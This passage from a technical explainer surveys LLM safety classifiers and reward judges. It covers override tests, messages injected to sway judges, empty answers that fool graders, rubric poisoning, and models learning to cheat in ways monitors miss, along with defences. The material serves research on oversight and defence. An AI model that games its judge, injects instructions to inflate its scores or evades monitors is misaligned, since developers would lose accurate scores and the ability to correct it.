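Choosing between existing policies needs the same protection. Suppose a message board for adults and one for children share a moderation service, and each post arrives with the name of the policy to apply. If the poster's browser supplies that name, someone on the children's board can ask for the adult policy. The service would then follow its rules and release a post that the children's policy would block, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because a customer had named it. A capability could prevent this by making permission to post on the children's board inseparable from the children's policy.

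Even when the software loads the right policy, the model reads it in the same stream as the text it judges. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes the recommended arrangement for gpt-oss-safeguard, with the policy in a developer message and the judged text in a user message. OpenAI trained the model to rank developer messages above user messages, but it does not always follow this ranking. In a chat test where a user message tried to override a system message, the larger safeguard model resisted the override 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. The general models they were trained from did better, at 78.0% and 63.9%. OpenAI found that the safeguard models tended to do worse on such tests and does not know why. It did not run the same tests on classification, where the results matter most.

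In the policy it wrote for its own tests, Artificial Analysis tells the model never to follow instructions inside the message. Such a warning is worth including, but Gros and Gleave found that warnings only sometimes protected judges.

Someone who writes a harmful text can also exploit the policy without changing it. Most policies make exceptions for education, news or fiction, and the writer can falsely present the text as one of these. Controlling who writes the policy does not prevent this, because the classifier is applying the right rules to a false claim.

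A classifier that learned its rules in training has no policy in its prompt for an attacker to override, though an attacker can still mislead it. But its rules take longer to change than a policy in a prompt. OpenAI says it can update the policies of its internal model, Safety Reasoner, faster than it could retrain a classifier. This flexibility takes a lot of computation, and in some recent launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

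### Letting a model check itself

The model that wrote a reply already has the whole conversation and whatever knowledge the reply required. Having it check that reply requires no extra model or training.

Brown and colleagues tested this in 2024 by prompting ordinary chat models to label requests and replies as harmful or harmless. In some tests, the same model served as both writer and judge. The attacks first targeted only the writer. In a harder version, the attacker also got the writer to include text in its reply meant to mislead the judge. The table shows attack success rates.

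| Model in both roles | No check | Writer attacked, judge reads reply | Both attacked, judge reads reply | Both attacked, judge reads request and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 0% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 45% | 1% | 21% | 6% |

The first attack made Vicuna write harmful text but did not stop it from recognising afterwards that the text was harmful. When the attack targeted Vicuna as both writer and judge, and the judge saw only the reply, it succeeded 67% of the time with or without the judge's check. Showing the judge the request as well made the check considerably more effective, which is consistent with Anthropic's later results with the exchange classifier.

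These figures are probably too high in absolute terms, since the researchers counted any reply without refusal words as harmful. They also don't prove that sharing weights caused the failures. Moderation services from OpenAI and Microsoft, which are separate from the model that writes the replies, let through 67% and 64% in the corresponding test, so a separate classifier also has to be accurate.

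Later research supports both sides of the argument. The model in *SDGO* recognised harmful requests far better than it resisted them, so its judgement was useful as a check. But the models in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* overrode their own warnings, and a check that depends on what the model writes could fail in the same way.

Anthropic's probe detects harm from the hidden states of the model writing the response, without prompting that model for a written verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the probe's scores for attempted jailbreaks agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with an external classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. The external classifier helps partly because it makes different mistakes. The probe still shares some weaknesses with the model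 it reads. Chua and colleagues found that certain disguises suppress the harm signal in a model's hidden states, and a probe that relies on a similar signal could miss those requests.

Self-checking is therefore reasonable as an extra layer of defence, or as the only layer in a small application whose users have little reason to attack it. It is a poor sole defence when the model has dangerous knowledge, because an attacker who misleads the model may defeat both its refusals and its check.

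### When a smaller classifier is better

A separate, smaller classifier is usually the better choice when the rules are stable, the owner has plenty of labelled examples and the service handles heavy traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In tests by Wen and colleagues, ThinkGuard, with 8 billion weights, averaged an F1 score of 74.8% across four test sets, compared with 71.2% for the much larger GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step. One of the four sets came from the same collection as ThinkGuard's training data, which probably helped it.

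Speed is another reason to use dedicated classifiers. Kumar and colleagues say that language models used as evaluators are typically five to ten times slower. Separate filters also do not depend on the generating model staying in its assigned role, which helps explain why Unit 42's filters stopped most Bad Likert Judge attacks.

Small classifiers are worse than larger models at interpreting text. OpenAI recommends its reasoning models for subjects too nuanced for smaller classifiers, for new kinds of harm and for rules with few examples. A small classifier may also be unable to decode disguised text that the model it checks can read and write, and so mistake a harmful reply for harmless text. Giving the classifier the user's request as well helps only if it can work out how the request and reply are related.

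Both companies combine the two approaches. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find material about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they lead to another check instead of a refusal. Its misses are more serious because the more accurate second stage never reviews them. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches only about 90%. Operators therefore set the first stage to flag exchanges even on weak evidence. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05%, or roughly one in every 110 exchanges it rechecked.

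## Language models as reward judges

A safety classifier's verdict determines what happens to one message, whereas training on a reward judge's scores changes the weights of the model that wrote the answers, and those changes remain after the judge stops running.

### Why a reward judge fits the deputy pattern

Suppose a developer trains one model to answer questions and uses a second model, the judge, to score the answers. The developer is the judge's principal. The first model can't set its own reward, but it writes the text that the judge reads, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. If an answer scores highly for a reason other than its quality, the judge has used the developer's authority to change the first model in a way the developer didn't want. The judge is then a confused deputy in the strict sense, like the model that approved a CV because of a hidden instruction.

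A job applicant has to think of the hidden instruction, but a writing model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it. The model produces many answers during training, and training reinforces those that score well, including any that do so because the judge made a mistake. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

An answer can also contain a message addressed to the judge. Lermen and Kvapil (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, added such messages to a tested model's answers. On ten questions about humour, one message raised the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5. GPT-4 ignored the same message, but a different one raised the average score it gave from 2.1 to 5.0. Lermen and Kvapil wrote the messages themselves, but worried that later models might add them unprompted.

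The confused deputy comparison is less exact when the same model writes an answer and assigns its reward, because Tymshare's customer and compiler were separate parties.

### Judges that reward empty answers

The main danger for a reward judge is verdict manipulation. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a training run collapsed. The researchers were training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using a 72-billion-weight Qwen model to judge its answers against reference answers. The smaller model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, it gave the same stock opening phrase 94% of the time and no longer answered meaningfully, yet the judge marked about 90% of its replies correct.

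The researchers then gave ten replies with no content to a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
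| Qwen2.5-7B, also trained on empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To make the last judge, the researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. The new judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. The ordinary examples produced most of the improvement in the average, while the truncated ones mattered more in the worst case. These tests used fixed replies, so a model trained against the new judge might still find other weaknesses.

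### Judges that finish the answer themselves

When a reward judge switches roles, it completes or repairs an answer and then scores its own work. Nobody receives the text it writes, so the harm is again a wrong score.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that the largest Qwen judges accepted more empty answers than mid-sized ones because they sometimes solved the question themselves and compared their own solution with the reference, ignoring the submitted answer. The researchers saw Claude 4 do this at times. When a judge does this, the writer of the submitted answer gets credit for the judge's work.

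When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve, the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. The 7-billion-parameter judge's rate also fell, from 12.8% to 0.7%, although the explanation that judges solve the question themselves was meant for larger models. Another result fits that explanation better. When the smaller judge reasoned first and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts, its acceptance rate on the grade-school questions rose to 87.6%. The rate barely changed on competition problems, which the smaller judge was much less likely to be able to solve.

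*LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of a judge repairing an answer. A step in a proof drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule that connected them. Language model judges accepted the step, apparently supplying the missing rule, while a formal proof checker rejected it.

### The mathematics of one model in both roles

In the usual arrangement, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, the writer and the reward model have separate weights, and training changes only the writer's. If one model does both jobs, both depend on the same weights θ. Training tries to raise the average score

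J(θ) = E[r<sub>θ</sub>(x, y)]

where x is a question, y is an answer that the model writes and r<sub>θ</sub> is the score it gives that answer. This average is a sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its score. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives a gradient (the direction that raises J fastest) with two terms:

∇J = E[r<sub>θ</sub>(x, y) · ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)] + E[∇r<sub>θ</sub>(x, y)]

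Here π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to x. The writer term makes high-scoring answers more likely, which improves the answers if the scores are right. The judge term raises the scores of answers the model already writes, without improving the answers.

Most training methods leave out the judge term because the software treats each score as a fixed number. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for its own confidence, measured from its token probabilities. When they optimised that confidence directly, which is roughly what the judge term does, accuracy rose at first and then the model collapsed. Training was stable when they used confidence only to decide which answers to reinforce. Their score was not a written verdict, so this is indirect evidence about judges.

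The judge still changes when the judge term is left out, because the updated model produces the next round of scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a procedure of this kind, in which the scores stay fixed within each round.

#### A worked example

Suppose a model writes either polished or plain answers, and both kinds are equally accurate. A single weight w sets both the probability that the model writes a polished answer and the score it gives polished answers. Both equal σ(w), which has a value of 0.5 and a slope of 0.25 at w = 0. The model always gives plain answers a score of 0.2.

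At w = 0, the average score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. The writer term is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.075, and the judge term is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The table shows one training step that adds the gradient to w.

| | Before the step | Both terms | Judge term left out | Separate, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the step | – | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Share of polished answers | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
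| Score for a polished answer | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.500 |
| Average score | 0.350 | 0.392 | 0.365 | 0.356 |

Even with the judge term left out, the score for the same polished answer rises from 0.500 to 0.519. That shift accounts for more than half of the increase in the average score, compared with a frozen judge, but the answers are no more accurate than before. The next step is also larger, about 0.080, because the gap between the two scores has widened.

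This example makes the judge more generous by design. In a real model, a step Δθ changes the score of a fixed answer by roughly Δθ · ∇r<sub>θ</sub>(x, y), which can be positive or negative. A developer can measure this drift by having each new version of the model score the same set of old answers.

### Results from self-judged training

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced a well-known version of this method. A model scored several of its own answers, and the researchers trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They then repeated the process with the new model. Its answers and judging improved, though the researchers expected the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods did poorly in mathematics and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

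Later results were often good. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, had models judge their own solutions to number puzzles and integration problems without reference answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that also wrote its own practice problems improved by 8% and beat GPT-4o at integration. *Grad2Reward* (2026) found that a small model learned almost as much from its own judgements as from those of much larger models.

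*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how the method can fail. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics and checked the results against an answer key the model never saw. The answer format left no room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 72% to about 94%, while the share that were correct went from about 21% to about 20%.

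Drift in the judge doesn't explain this. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed and gave it the trained model's wrong answers, it accepted 89% of them, up from 65% before training. The model had learned to write more convincing wrong answers. In a control run that rewarded matches with the answer key instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

How much a judge can overrate a model depends on how often the model is wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

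acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · m

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at about 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. This may partly explain why some results were good and others bad. Simonds and Lopez also chose tasks where checking is easier than solving, since an integral can be checked by differentiating it.

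Self-judging is less reliable where a model can't see the consequences of its choices. *S3Gym* (2026) had models score their own moves in games and compared those scores with the actual rewards. In chess, agreement was close to random, and the models were more overconfident than in any other game.

Zhou's most effective repair was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the submitted one. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when told only to rework the problem. When Zhou used this judge for training, its false acceptance rate stayed at zero. So a judge can safely write a solution if it then compares that solution with the submitted answer. In the study of empty answers, the danger was that the judge's solution replaced the submitted answer. Zhou's repair works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is short enough to match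 exactly, so it wouldn't work for grading an essay.

### Preference for their own output

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies which found that judging models prefer their own output, and two which found that they prefer text to which they assign high probability. These biases may be related, because a model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability.

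Zhao, Kang and colleagues used that preference as the whole reward, scoring each answer by the probability the model gave it. Longer answers have lower total probability, so the model's answers quickly became very short and its accuracy fell. Averaging the score over the answer's length made the answers too long instead.

Zhou's results suggest that judges from the same model family share weaknesses. After one round of training, the Qwen model's acceptance rate for its own wrong answers had risen by 25 points. The rate rose by 25 and 20 points for two larger Qwen judges, 15 for a Gemma judge and 9 for a Llama judge. But the Gemma judge accepted more wrong answers than the Qwen model did, both before and after training, so a judge from another family isn't always stricter.

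### The range of attacks on judges

Training can expose a judge's weaknesses by accident, and people can attack a judge on purpose. Almasoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of judging models and selected 45. They divide attacks into those that corrupt the judge before use and those that mislead it during use.

| What the attacker controls | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Some of the judge's training data | Poisoning 1% of the data tripled the attacker's scores |
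| The rubric | Accuracy on harmlessness judgements fell by up to 27.9% |
| The text to be judged | Short phrases found with a small model also raised scores from larger ones |
| The judge's own instructions | Success rates averaged 15 points higher than for attacks through the text |

The rubric attack is especially relevant to training. It changed only the wording of the criteria, and the judge still did well on standard tests, but models trained on the judge's verdicts picked up its bias. Independent reviewers even rated the altered rubrics as better than the originals. Developers should therefore restrict who can edit a rubric, as with a classifier's policy, because anyone who edits it has some control over the weights of models trained on the judge's verdicts.

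In one study in the survey, a committee of seven different models reduced attack success to between 10% and 19%. In Zhou's results, however, a committee of three judges from different families still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Training directly against the committee's verdict didn't solve the problem either. The judges tended to accept the same convincing mistakes, so their votes were not independent.

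### Checking an answer against a false reference

Liu and colleagues propose a defence for judges that have a reference answer. The judge assesses each answer twice, once against the true reference and once against a deliberately false one. For example, if the question asks for the capital of France, the false reference might be "penguin". A correct answer should pass the first check and fail the second. An answer that passes both has probably manipulated the judge, because the verdict doesn't depend on the reference.

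The researchers tested this on 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack that restated the question without answering it.

| Judge | Attacks accepted with one check | Overall accuracy with one check | Overall accuracy with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 65.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 66.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.8% | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 39.5% | 40.0% |

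The defence worked very well with the stronger judges and hardly at all with the weaker ones. It requires a second check of each answer that passes the first, and it rejects a few more correct answers. GPT-4o recognised 97.8% of correct answers with one check and 94.7% with both.

But the attack was unusually easy, because the judge's instructions were to accept input that "aligns with the question", and a restated question arguably does. A judge with clearer instructions would probably have accepted fewer of these attacks.

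The defence would probably also miss the kind of role switching that Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspected. If a judge solves the question itself and compares its own solution with the reference, it will accept an empty answer when given the true reference and reject it when given the false one, just as it would with an honest, correct answer.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Freezing or separating the judge

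A frozen judge can't drift, but it gives the writer a fixed target. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues took their confidence scores from a frozen copy of the model, the writer learned to exploit them after about 100 steps. It added an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scores came from the current model. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports the same exploit with a judge that graded written solutions. Rewards were perfect while test accuracy was near zero, until the researchers imposed a strict answer format.

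Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a frozen judge also limits what the writer can learn. Once the judge can't distinguish between the writer's answers, the writer can't learn from its scores. Their system updates a separate judge using pairs of answers, which are labeled better or worse based on how they were produced, not on the judge's own scores. For example, an answer assembled from solved subtasks is ranked above one written in a single attempt. Some of these labels will be wrong, since breaking up a task doesn't always produce a better answer. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods they compared it with got worse after two.

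*Grad2Reward* suggests that a separate judge may add little to average performance, so the main reason to use one despite the extra memory and computation is to avoid sharing the writer's blind spots. Zhou's tests show that a separate judge still shares some of them.

#### Limiting each score

A developer can tie each score to one answer and limit the score's range so that no single score dominates. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) goes further and uses the judge's score only to adjust another reward within limits.

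Such limits can lose their effect if the software rescales the scores. A common method subtracts a group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. With two answers, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 become −1 and +1. Raising both by 0.3 gives the same result, so the method corrects for a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount. But scores of 0.50 and 0.51 also become −1 and +1, so a tiny advantage gained by manipulation can count as much as a large difference in quality.

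#### Checking with programs

Rule-based programs that check answers avoid the weaknesses of a language model judge, but they may be too strict, because they often fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. In tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, a rule-based mathematics checker correctly judged 67% of a standard set of answers, compared with 94% for their retrained 7-billion-parameter judge.

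*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a system in which programs and other task-specific verifiers score the tasks they can check, and a judging model compares answers on the rest. During the judge's training, another model reduces the reward for correct preferences reached through faulty reasoning. This check improved results by 0.5% to 3% on each test.

A model can also learn to judge from outside checks. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a small model learned to assess the safety of its own replies by matching a much larger judge, and agreed with it about 89% of the time after roughly 100 steps. In mathematics, it learned from a program instead. The small model can learn the outside judge's mistakes, but its verdicts aren't based only on its own judgment.

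#### Keeping a judge out of training

A held-out judge never supplies rewards, so a developer can use it to look for reward hacking. Zhou used a hidden answer key in this way. If the developer also trains on the detector, the model can learn to evade it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalising a model whenever a monitor caught it cheating taught it to cheat in ways the monitor missed. The researchers instead used the monitor to confine the cheating to certain weights, which they then removed.

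A held-out judge uses computation without directly improving the model. It also loses some of its independence each time the developer uses its results to choose between versions of the model.

### When the judge is part of the system

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, by Dietz at the University of New Hampshire, extends this concern to the whole field of search systems. In its argument, a judge at first agrees well with people, but developers then build it into their products, for example to rank results or choose training data. The products get better at scoring well with the judge, so rankings of the products based on its scores partly measure how closely each one imitates it. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search engine, which would then get a perfect score.

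Dietz accepts that building a judge into a system can improve it and that people often prefer the results, but objects to using the same judge to measure the improvement. Adding more judges or varying their prompts doesn't remove the problem, because developers can build those into their systems too.

Dietz proposes collecting new human judgements of the current systems in every round of evaluation. This is slow and expensive, which is why people started using models as judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains models on human ratings, so the ratings stay independent and give a fair measurement only if the developer keeps them out of training until the evaluation is over.
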